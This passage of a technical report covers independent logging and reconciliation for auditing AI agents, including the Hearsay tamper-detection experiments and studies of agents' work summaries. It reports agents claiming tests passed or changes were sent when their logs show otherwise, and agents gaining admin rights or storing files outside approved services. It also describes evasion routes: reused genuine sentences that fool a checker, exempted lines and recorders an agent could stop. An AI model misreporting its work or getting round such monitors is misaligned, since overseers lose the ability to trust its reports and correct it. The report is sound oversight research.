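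Signing raised the average time for a very short request on a local network from about 0.1 to 1.6 milliseconds. Replay added more overhead than signing. With two witnesses per file server, each server's throughput fell to about a third, because it also had to replay the requests of two other servers.

PeerReview required changes to the software under review. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running unmodified software in a virtual machine. A monitor logs the network messages and any other input that could change the outcome, such as the exact timing of a hardware signal. A customer can replay the log on a reference copy. The customer doesn't have to trust the operator's monitor, because a falsified log will either conflict with fingerprints the customer already holds or fail to reproduce the messages the customer received.

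Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on the online game Counterstrike and found that the method could detect all 26 cheats they examined, although players might be able to rebuild 22 of them to avoid detection. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and the log grew by about 148 MB an hour after compression, or 1.2 GB in an eight-hour day.

Replay tests whether a machine ran the expected software, so it doesn't detect faults in that software. A reference copy of SWE-agent, for example, would discard the same replies as the original. An auditor would find the discarded replies only by reading the logged messages.

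### A proxy between the harness and the model

A model proxy relays each request from the harness to the AI provider and each reply back, and it can save both before the harness processes the reply, so it would keep the replies that SWE-agent discards. It can also save the exact time of each message, along with the system prompt and tool definitions, which Anthropic leaves out of its transcripts. But like a session transcript, it doesn't show what happened between the model's tool call and the harness's report of the result.

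A harness or a script that the agent writes can bypass the proxy by contacting the provider directly. A company can make this harder by keeping the provider's access key in the proxy and blocking the provider's addresses for everything else on its network. When the harness runs in the provider's cloud, its requests to the model never cross the company's network, so the company's proxy can't relay them.

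The delay should be small compared with the seconds a model often takes to reply. The closest measurements come from tools that copy the same messages inside the computer.

### The operating-system kernel

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It does this by making requests known as system calls. A recorder in the kernel can log these requests whether they come from a file tool, a shell command or a script.

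Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a recorder, *AgentSight*, for Linux with eBPF, a technology that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. AgentSight collects two streams of events: the agent's messages to and from the model, and system calls from the agent and any program it starts. It copies the messages at the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption.

AgentSight then uses three clues to link a system call to the reply that caused it:

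- **Process tree:** The agent, or a program that the agent started, made the call.
- **Time:** The call came within a short window after the reply, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call.

In a staged attack, hidden instructions in a web page made a coding agent read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to a second language model, which identified the attack. This single test doesn't show how often AgentSight misses events.

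AgentSight can also lose track of work that continues after the session ends. Suppose the agent asks the system's scheduler to run, every hour, the script that checks the supplier's website. The scheduler starts the script, so the script is outside the agent's process tree, and the hourly runs continue long after the time window has closed.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each new prompt a number and attaching that number to the process handling it. The number passes to any file that the process writes, and from the file to any program that later opens or runs it. The scheduled script would therefore carry the number of the prompt that led to it. In two staged attacks, one using the scheduler and one using a file of instructions that a later session read, AgentLoupe traced the actions back to the original prompt.

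Bao and colleagues describe this coverage as complete, which goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should. They did measure the extra time that AgentLoupe and AgentSight added to three tasks in Claude Code:

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe without label spreading | AgentLoupe |
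|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The first column comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran each task three times. The other columns come from Bao and colleagues, who ran each task five times. Ordinary variation between runs can be as large as some of these differences, as the negative figure shows. *ActPlane* (2026), which uses eBPF to enforce rules on agents, reports a similar range of 1.9% to 8.4%.

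Monitoring adds very little time to each system call. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured between 149 and 240 nanoseconds per call for tools that check every file a program opens. At 240 nanoseconds, an agent that opened 20,000 files in a second would lose about 5 milliseconds. Writing the events to disk takes additional time.

It is hard to tell what an action meant from a kernel recorder's log. The recorder can log that a browser sent 2,000 bytes to the supplier's server, but the system call doesn't show whether those bytes were a draft or a signed renewal. Copying the text at the encryption library helps only if the program uses a library that the recorder supports.

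The recorder also captures only system calls to the kernel it runs on, so a recorder on the laptop would miss those made inside Cowork's virtual machine. An agent with administrator rights could stop the recorder, although Zheng and colleagues call the kernel boundary tamper-proof. Some of OpenAI's agents gained such rights on a package server.

### A gateway

A gateway's record depends on how much of each request it can interpret. If a network gateway doesn't decrypt traffic, it logs domains and times, while a mail gateway can log each recipient and a fingerprint of each attachment. An MCP gateway similarly logs connector calls.

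*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a gateway that would be harder for agents to bypass. It keeps the agent's credentials in a separate component, which has to sign every call before a service will accept it. The component logs each call when it signs or refuses it, and the log entry includes the agent, the person the agent acts for and the target. Refused calls never reach the service, so the service's own log can't contain them.

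This design doesn't cover actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file. The harness can report those actions, and the log labels them as coming from the harness. An agent could also bypass the signer by using a credential from another source, such as the cookies in an employee's browser.

*Right to History* (2026) reports that a recorder that every action must pass through adds a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action and can handle about 400 actions a second. That is fast enough for tool calls but would be far too slow for individual file reads. A search program might open 20,000 files in one second, which would take 50 seconds to record.

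### The receiving service

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) distinguishes a tool's output, such as a message reporting success, from its effect, the change in the outside system. The receiving service records the effect whether the request came through a connector, a script or a browser.

The chat service has no record of attempts blocked before they reached it, and it may be unable to tell the agent from the employee. It receives every message the agent posts there, but the agent can also use a different service or an account that the company doesn't know about. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents stored files with an outside service, so an auditor who requested logs only from OpenAI's usual suppliers would have missed those files.

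Using a log that a service already keeps adds no delay to the agent's work. If the service also signed receipts, each request would take about 1.5 milliseconds longer, judging by PeerReview's measurements on 2007 hardware. Getting the log and learning to read it is usually the larger burden.

The next table shows what each of these records would contain for five actions if a company has turned on file auditing and its kernel recorder also copies messages to and from the model.

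| Action | Model proxy | Kernel recorder on the laptop | Gateway | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness discards a reply with three tool calls | The reply | The reply | Nothing | Nothing |
| A script opens 200 contracts on the shared drive | The command and its output | Each file | Nothing, if the drive is inside the network | Each file, under the employee's account |
| A scheduled script saves a file a week later | The command that scheduled it | The new file, possibly without a link to the agent | Nothing | The new file, under the employee's account |
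| A script emails a contract with a stored password | The command and its output | The script and its connection | The email, if it passes the mail gateway | The email |
| An agent in the provider's cloud submits a web form | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The form's values |

A model proxy is of little use for monitoring file reads, and a kernel recorder adds little when a company's agents run in the cloud. For web forms and emails, the receiving service's log is the best choice if the company can get it.

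### How to reconcile two records

Reconciliation turns two separate logs into a list of specific questions. It has five steps:

1. **Fix the scope.** Before opening either log, write down which agent, accounts, period and types of action the check covers, and what counts as one action. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before they examine any records. This stops either side from redefining the scope later to remove an awkward entry.
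2. **Normalise the entries.** Put both logs into the same form, with the same time zone and the same way of writing file paths. The fields that *AARM* uses to define an action are a good starting point, including the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identity behind it and the time. Combine entries that describe a single action, such as the forty web requests that follow one click.
3. **Match the entries.** Use a correlation identifier wherever both logs have one. Match the rest on time and arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and let each entry match only once.
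4. **List the unmatched entries in both directions.** Some will be only in the primary audit log and others only in the independent record.
5. **Explain or escalate each one.** An explanation needs evidence of its own. If nobody can find any, the entry goes to someone with the authority to investigate.

AgentSight can match its two streams using a time window of less than a second because both come from the same computer. In Anthropic's sample transcript, by contrast, the harness could have opened the file at any point in a 27-second period. A company can compare the clocks of two systems by sending a harmless test action through both, then choose the narrowest window that allows for the difference.

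A wide time window can produce false matches. If an agent posts "Done" to the same channel twice in a minute and the other log has only one post, the auditor can report that one is missing but can't tell which from the time and text. Matching on arguments also fails if the log doesn't contain them. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call without the query, which would leave an auditor to match on time alone.

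| Entry appears only in | Possible explanations | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The primary audit log | The action failed; the independent recorder dropped it; the action took a route that the recorder doesn't cover | The receiving service's data; the recorder's count of lost events |
| The independent record | The harness didn't log the action; a scheduled script carried it out; an employee used the same account | The name of the program that connected; the list of scheduled jobs; the employee |

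### A worked example

Suppose a company reconciles one week of an agent's emails, uploads and chat posts. The primary audit log has 90 entries and the independent record has 80. The company matches 72 entries between the two, which leaves 18 only in the primary log and 8 only in the independent record.

Two shares follow from these numbers:

- 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. The primary log contains 90% of the actions in the independent record.
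- 72 ÷ 90 = 0.80. The independent record contains 80% of the actions in the primary log.

The first share estimates how complete the primary log is. METR checked the transcripts against the agents' message board in the same way. The second share estimates how complete the independent record is, provided the entries in the primary log are real.

Together, the two logs contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different actions. To estimate how many actions are in neither log, the company can use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

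Here, the independent record caught 80% of the actions in the primary log. If it caught the same share of all the agent's actions, its 80 entries are 80% of the total:

total = 80 ÷ (72 ÷ 90) = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The estimate is 100 actions, so about 2 are in neither record:

| | In the independent record | Not in the independent record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the primary log | 72 | 18 | 90 |
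| Not in the primary log | 8 | 2 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Chance alone could move the estimated total by about three in a case like this. The assumptions behind it matter more. Every entry has to describe a real action within the scope, and every match has to be correct. The company should therefore finish explaining the unmatched entries before it calculates a total, because what it finds can change the answer:

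| What the company finds | Calculation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90 × 80 ÷ 72 | 100 |
| 9 unmatched entries in the primary log never took effect | 81 × 80 ÷ 72 | 90 |
| 3 unmatched entries in the independent record were the employee's own actions | 90 × 77 ÷ 72 | 96 |
| 4 of the matches were wrong | 90 × 80 ÷ 68 | 106 |

The method also assumes that the two records miss actions independently, so that an action missing from one record is no more likely than other actions to be missing from the second. This is often false. Suppose the agent also submitted 20 web forms through a browser on the provider's servers, where neither record could capture them. The true total would be 120, but the company would still estimate 100, because its records would still contain 90 and 80 entries, with 72 matches.

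Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because the two records then have more actions in common than they would if their misses were unrelated. With unrelated misses, records containing 90 and 80 of the same 120 actions would share only about 60. A burst of activity that overloads both recorders has the same effect.

The estimate can also be too high. If one record mostly covers emails and the other mostly covers chat posts, they'll have few matches, which inflates the estimate. Calculating a separate total for each type of action reduces this problem.

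An estimate of two unrecorded actions doesn't identify them, and one could be the most important upload. Nor can it replace evidence that no action could avoid both records. It is more useful as a warning, since a high estimate indicates serious gaps in the logs even after the company has explained every entry it can find.

### Privacy and the second store

An independent record can become a security risk. A model proxy that saves everything holds a second copy of each contract the agent read, along with any passwords or personal data in the agent's messages. Pirch and colleagues say that agents' logging must be selective for this reason, and that companies must control who can read the logs.

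Matching records rarely requires the full text. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the contract upload, the fields might be the time, account, destination and a fingerprint of the file. The auditor can then check that both records refer to the same file without being able to read it. PeerReview similarly shrank its logs by storing fingerprints in place of the parts of messages that the replay didn't need.

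Someone can work out a short value, such as a price or a phone number, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible value and comparing each with the one in the log. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored outside the log. A fingerprint also changes completely if a program re-saves a PDF with a new date inside it, so two copies of the same contract may have different fingerprints.

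Different people need different parts of a record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving auditors details such as policy versions and credential scopes, while giving someone affected by an action only the information about that action. A company can apply the same principle to reconciliation by giving the staff who match entries no access to the original messages.

Kernel recorders can also capture employees' own work, because employees use the same computers as their agents. AgentSight limits its record to the agent and the programs it starts, but AgentLoupe's labels can spread further. If an employee opens a file that the agent wrote, her word processor inherits the agent's label, and the recorder may start logging her work as part of the agent's. AgentLoupe's expiry times and exclusion lists can reduce this spread, and a company should set them before it installs the recorder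 on staff laptops.

### Encrypted traffic

A recorder that only copies encrypted traffic from the network can't read the contents. AgentSight can read them, and so can the model proxy, the MCP gateway and the receiving service, because an encrypted connection ends at each of those three.

These recorders can still miss part of the text. AgentLoupe, for example, captures at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record and marks longer ones as incomplete. A company that doesn't want to decrypt anything can match transfers to the primary log by destination, time and size. This might be enough to notice a 20 MB upload missing from the log, but not to tell which contract it contained.

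### What reconciliation costs

The measured delays are small for most agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a model. The larger expense is likely to be paying people to examine unmatched entries. The worked example, which covered one agent, produced 26 of these in a week. At ten minutes each, they would take a person more than four hours to examine.

To reduce the work of reconciliation, the company can use software to handle mismatches with a recurring cause, such as a connector that always logs a post twice, once someone has confirmed the cause. It can also check some types of action more thoroughly than others, for example by reconciling every email and upload but only a random sample of file reads.

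Haeberlen and colleagues warn that checking only parts of a log can miss a fault with lasting effects. They suggest always including the parts where such a fault is most likely. For an agent, those might be the sessions in which it received new credentials or created a scheduled job.

A company can also postpone the comparison. In PeerReview's tests, servers that postponed their checks until quiet periods could handle short bursts at almost their normal speed. A nightly reconciliation would work the same way, but the company would discover an upload missing from the log only hours after the file had left.

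### When one operator controls both records

Two logs are of little use to an outsider if the same administrators can edit both. The administrators could delete the record of an upload from the agent's log and the gateway's log, and the two would still match.

Within a company, giving the two logs to different teams makes this harder, as long as neither team has administrator rights over the other's system. The independent recorder should also send each entry to another machine immediately, so that an agent that takes over the laptop can't delete earlier entries.

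*Agent Authenticator* offers outsiders a stronger arrangement. Each signed call carries the latest fingerprint of the log, so every service the agent contacts receives a checkpoint that the operator can't take back. The component also sends a signed signal at regular intervals while it is running. An administrator can still switch it off, and the missing signals will show when that happened but not what the agent did in the meantime.

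Complete independence may be impossible, particularly in a small company with one administrator. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that the record then state who checked it, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the agent and which assumptions they shared. Customers would benefit from knowing, for example, that the same administrator runs the harness and the gateway, a detail that a report marked only "verified" would omit.

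The same problem arises when an agent runs in an AI provider's cloud, where customers can't install their own recorder. If the provider offered two logs, a customer could compare them to find accidental gaps, but both might omit the same action. To check for such omissions, the customer needs a record from a service the provider doesn't run, such as the supplier's web server or the company's own file server.

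## Experiments on detecting missing and false entries

Reconciliation is worth doing only if it finds most missing and false entries without many false alarms. Dai and colleagues measured both with a benchmark called Hearsay, in which they altered coding agents' records and compared them with a ledger kept outside the harness. Other researchers have measured how much of an agent's work appears in its summary for the user, which may be the only record anyone reads.

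### How the Hearsay tests worked

The researchers tested five harnesses. Aider, Cline and OpenCode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent are research tools. They ran each harness twice on each of 14 programming tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks imitated failures from real products, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 for the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for the next 140, and then GPT-5.5 for 84 runs on three of the harnesses.

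To create altered records, a script copied a record and introduced one omission, rewrite or fabrication. Early versions of the script left clues, such as token counts that no longer added up. The researchers improved it until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered records side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, down from 83.7%. Guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro still did better than chance, at 61%, so some alterations probably left clues that it could use.

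The researchers had searched sixteen frameworks, including all five harnesses, for a record an outsider could check, and found none. A finer grading of the frameworks shows why. Fourteen either keep no lasting session record or rewrite or delete parts of it in normal use. Aider only adds to its record, but the record is an ordinary file. DeepSeek's harness adds a checksum, but calculates it itself. The search left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

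### A valid hash chain on false records

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to Aider's own record, then made Aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement that the model had rerun every test and that all had passed.

The chain verified on all 28 records, since the harness had calculated it from the false entries.

### What readers noticed

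Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each read the records one at a time. They also received the final code changes and the failing test's output from before the run. They identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. The models could therefore interpret the records and use them to find the fault.

The models were much worse at telling whether someone had altered a record. The table gives the results for 115 altered copies and their 115 originals. Twenty volunteers also read the copies, and three of them judged each one.

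| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged (false alarms) | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Fabrications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini found the most alterations, largely because it flagged so many records. If 10 of a company's 100 records had been altered, Gemini would, at these rates, flag eight or nine of them along with about 38 sound records. Claude would flag about five altered records and five sound ones, so about half of its flags would be false and it would miss about half of the alterations.

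Every reader noticed fewer omissions than fabrications, probably because an added statement can conflict with the rest of the record, while a removed one leaves nothing to examine. The Aider records fit this explanation. When the researchers asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

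Claude identified all 14 records with the invented statement about tests. DeepSeek flagged 11, the same number as among the honest records, so its answers again didn't separate false records from honest ones. Claude's result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked it only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report all 14 times. A company that uses a model to review logs should therefore ask the model explicitly whether each claim has support.

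The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% this way, Gemini 96% and DeepSeek 94%, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage gave 69%, 41% and 48%. Even those lower figures are generous, because they count tool results that the harness had saved. Between 4% and 15% of each model's quotations didn't appear in the material.

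Giving the models the outside ledger as well barely changed how often they identified the fault. Dai and colleagues didn't ask the models to check the ledger for signs of alteration, and used ordinary software to compare the two records. A model asked to make that comparison might do better than the results in the table.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

To build the ledger, a proxy saved every request to the model and every reply, and a second recorder logged each program that started and each file that changed. Software then split the harness's record into messages, tool calls and tool results, and searched the ledger for the exact text of each. An entry with no match may have been fabricated or rewritten. To find omissions, the software also looked for ledger entries missing from the harness's record.

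Each harness needs its own rules for splitting up its record, which took 15 to 26 lines of code. The software also needs exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself, such as error messages.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writes false records as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
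| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with later ones |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The Claude runs show why it matters to check for both missing and false entries. Of the 17 alterations that the software missed, 15 were in SWE-agent's records, where the researchers had searched only for omissions. The runs were also an easier test than a real audit, because they provided an unaltered original to compare with, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

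The DeepSeek runs are closer to an auditor's position because the software examined each record alone. It found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. Three of the five fabrications it missed repeated text already in the ledger. The other two were in parts of the record that the rules didn't check, including a user's prompt. This second kind of miss could be serious in a dispute, because a harness could add to a prompt an instruction or approval that the user never gave, and this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

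The researchers finalized every rule and exemption for the 84 GPT-5.5 runs before any record existed. The software found 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 fabrications. The search for omissions also correctly flagged 15 of the unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them.

In November 2026, the researchers added Cline and OpenCode runs under the same rules. The script they had planned to use found only three of OpenCode's eight omissions because it couldn't properly read the exported database. They found all eight after decoding the export, which brought the total to 52 of 56. Under the original plan, the result would be 47 of 56.

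Each call through the proxy was delayed by a median of only about 1.2 milliseconds. The storage overhead was larger. On the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it was used to check, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. They calculate that 1.08 times as much space would be enough.

### Where the false alarms came from

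The number of false alarms on the DeepSeek runs depends on which exemptions count. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a session ended just after a tool had run. In that case, the harness may save the tool's final output without sending it to the model. The record then contains a real entry that the proxy never received, and the software flags it as false.

Dai and colleagues had foreseen this for Cline but not for SWE-agent, where it affected 27 of 28 records, or for mini-SWE-agent. They extended the exemption and added one for error messages in Aider, which left one false alarm in 115. But they had already read the records when they made these changes, so that figure partly reflects fitting the rules to the test. The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the exemptions were already in place.

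There were no false alarms in 84 records, but this doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate were 3%, 84 records would produce no false alarms about 8% of the time. Including the two later harnesses brings the total to 0 of 140, which a 3% rate would produce only about 1% of the time. Both calculations treat the records as independent, although they come from the same 14 tasks.

The researchers also checked whether the software avoided false alarms only because it accepted almost anything. They compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the software flagged all of them.

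A company with a different harness would have to write new rules and should expect many false alarms at first. It could find their causes by testing the rules on records it knows to be sound. But each exemption leaves part of the record unchecked. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the software missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a session's final output. The exemption covered that line, though it may be the one a reviewer most wants to check.

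### An attacker who knew the rules

The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add a false entry that the software would accept. It tried this on 50 records in each of two rounds. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded.

The software checked only whether the agent had ever written a sentence, so it would accept a copy of any sentence in the ledger, even at the wrong point in the record. For example, if an agent wrote "All tests pass" early in a session and later broke the code, an attacker could copy that sentence to the end of the record without being detected.

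The remedy is to let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record. The first version of this rule exempted repeated messages, because some harnesses save the same message twice, and most of the reused sentences still passed the check. The researchers then limited the exemption to tool results. In the second round, they told the attacker about the repaired rule, and the attacker failed on all 50 records.

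The stricter rule flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline records from the DeepSeek runs, while the original rule flagged none. The results in the table above use the original rule, which a well-informed attacker could evade by repeating a genuine sentence.

### Checking the ledger against the provider's copy

An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it to match a false record. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the software produced the same findings when it used the provider's copies.

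For the two harnesses the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of Cline's 268 calls and 234 of OpenCode's 316. These copies also matched, but the researchers had no outside evidence for the quarter or so of calls that were not returned. Word-for-word matching also needs complete copies, so it would be harder with Anthropic's transcripts, which contain placeholders and shortened entries.

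The provider's copy can confirm what the harness sent to the model, but not whether it was true. The researchers tested this weakness in 14 runs of mini-SWE-agent by adding code that changed a failed test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record. The false result then appeared in the record and in the proxy's log, and would have appeared in any copy the provider kept.

The second recorder still had evidence of the failure because it had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes (zero normally means success). Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing result to change. Checking the exit codes caught all 11 and raised no alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

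An exit code can reveal a failed test but not much else. If a harness changed a price while passing a contract to the model, the program that read the contract would still have finished successfully. To catch the change, an auditor would need the file itself or a copy of the program's output recorded outside the harness.

Two of the 14 runs ended with the software fault unfixed. Claude correctly reported this when it had only the harness's record, but when it also had the ledger, it said the agent had fixed the fault both times. Two runs are too few to show a pattern, but a reviewer who receives a second log should know which of its entries only repeat what the harness reported.

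### Actions that the comparison would miss

The detection rates measure how well the software finds changes to the saved conversation between the model and the harness, not what share of an agent's actions it can find. The ledger listed programs and changed files, but except in the test of exit codes, the software didn't compare these with the harness's record, which has no matching entries.

If a script uploaded a contract, for example, the harness's record and the proxy's log could match even if both omitted the upload. The second recorder would log that the script started, but someone would have to examine that entry separately. That recorder also logged only file changes, so it couldn't show which contracts a program had read.

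None of the tests involved a web browser or a connector. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the agents could reach the network only through the proxy. This prevented them from bypassing the ledger, but most office work doesn't allow such a strict limit. The runs were also short, and one research team operated every system. Longer sessions could bring problems that these tests didn't include, such as overloaded recorders or scripts that keep running after the harness closes.

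The paper is a preprint, and no other team appears to have repeated its tests. The researchers partly make up for this by using models from three vendors and publishing their predictions before each experiment. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written, and the paper lists those that failed.

### How much agents' own summaries mention

An agent usually ends a task with a short summary for the user. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the harness's log in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions.

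Brevity accounts for much of this. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a session with those numbers would have a maximum score of:

4 ÷ 59 = 0.068, or 6.8%

An agent that accurately wrote "I updated the 12 test files" would get credit for one action instead of 12. The average is higher than 6.8% because some sessions are short, and two claims can cover 40% of a session with five actions. The study also used only the final message of each session, so it counted work as omitted even if the agent had described it earlier.

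A second measure has a similar limit. A model read each summary and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of real items that are listed. A list of four actions from a session of 59 would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13, even if all four were correct.

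The 9.4% figure is weak evidence that agents conceal their work, because summaries omitted only 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. A sparse summary therefore seems to be normal even when the work goes well. The figure is much better evidence that a company can't use these summaries as an audit log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but their method failed validation. For a sample of 99 claims, a model judged that the log supported 67%, while a person judged that it supported 36%, so they drew no conclusion from the overall count. Some individual cases are still informative. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run. Another reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no command to send them.

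The study assumes the harness's log is accurate. If a harness left a tool call out of its log, as SWE-agent can, a true claim about that call would look unsupported, and the study would count too few actions in that session.

### Other evidence on agents' reports

Testing how well a model can answer questions from a record avoids some of the problems with counting actions. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model nearly 4,800 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks. The model scored 52% when given only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, 74% when given everything that had appeared on the terminal screen, and 93% when given the full session record.

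The gap was nearly as large, 55% versus 91%, for questions that two other models rated as relevant to a supervisor. In one task, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users but left this out of its progress reports. A supervisor who read only those reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

Length explains only part of this gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at the same length, scores rose by about eight points. The most common problem was that a report mentioned something without enough detail to answer the question, and adding another brief mention made no measurable difference.

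In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied false claims, a question the earlier study had to leave open. They checked 435 reports from the same SWE-chat collection against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so this figure doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

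They also built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each report with the session record. Its average F1 score across faithful and unfaithful reports was 0.93, about 0.13 higher than when the same model was given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. In Hearsay, the models that struggled to notice altered records had no second account of the conversation to compare them with. The tasks and models differ too much to compare the results directly, but both studies had their best results when they compared two accounts.

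The detector from Yang and colleagues still relies on the harness's record. If the harness recorded a failed test as passed, the detector would probably fail to flag a false report that the test had passed. A company would need to check the record against an outside ledger before using that record to check the report.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but a reviewer who can't check every report could reasonably start with those that claim everything worked.

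## What laws and standards require of agent logs

Reconciliation depends on an independent record, and companies are more likely to keep one if a law or standard requires it. The EU's AI Act and US health privacy law contain binding logging rules. Several technical standards that could add detail were still drafts in September 2026.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems and are split between the system provider and the deployer. The system provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Anthropic is the system provider for Cowork, but a company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's models would normally be the system provider for that agent.

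| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | The system must be technically able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose calls for, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control | The same |

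In Article 12, "lifetime" is how long the system must be able to log events, not how long anyone must keep the entries. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the system provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for an agent that screens job applicants, so the provider has to decide whether a file read or a click is a relevant event.

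The other two articles, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, set the six-month minimum. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A deployer that relies on OpenAI's compliance logs, which expire after 30 days, would have to download them to meet the minimum. Six months would cover some late discoveries, such as the Medicare access that OpenAI reported after 84 days, but not a gap like Copilot's, which may have lasted eleven months.

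Both retention duties apply only to logs that the system provider or deployer controls. If an outside company hosts a connector and keeps its log, the provider and deployer may not have to preserve it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that even for logs they control, mid-sized companies often can't prove that their retention policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

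Articles 19 and 26(6) also cover only logs that the AI system itself generates, which for an agent would normally mean the harness's log. The duties don't clearly extend to the log of a mail gateway run by another team.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

An agent can be high-risk because of its intended use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

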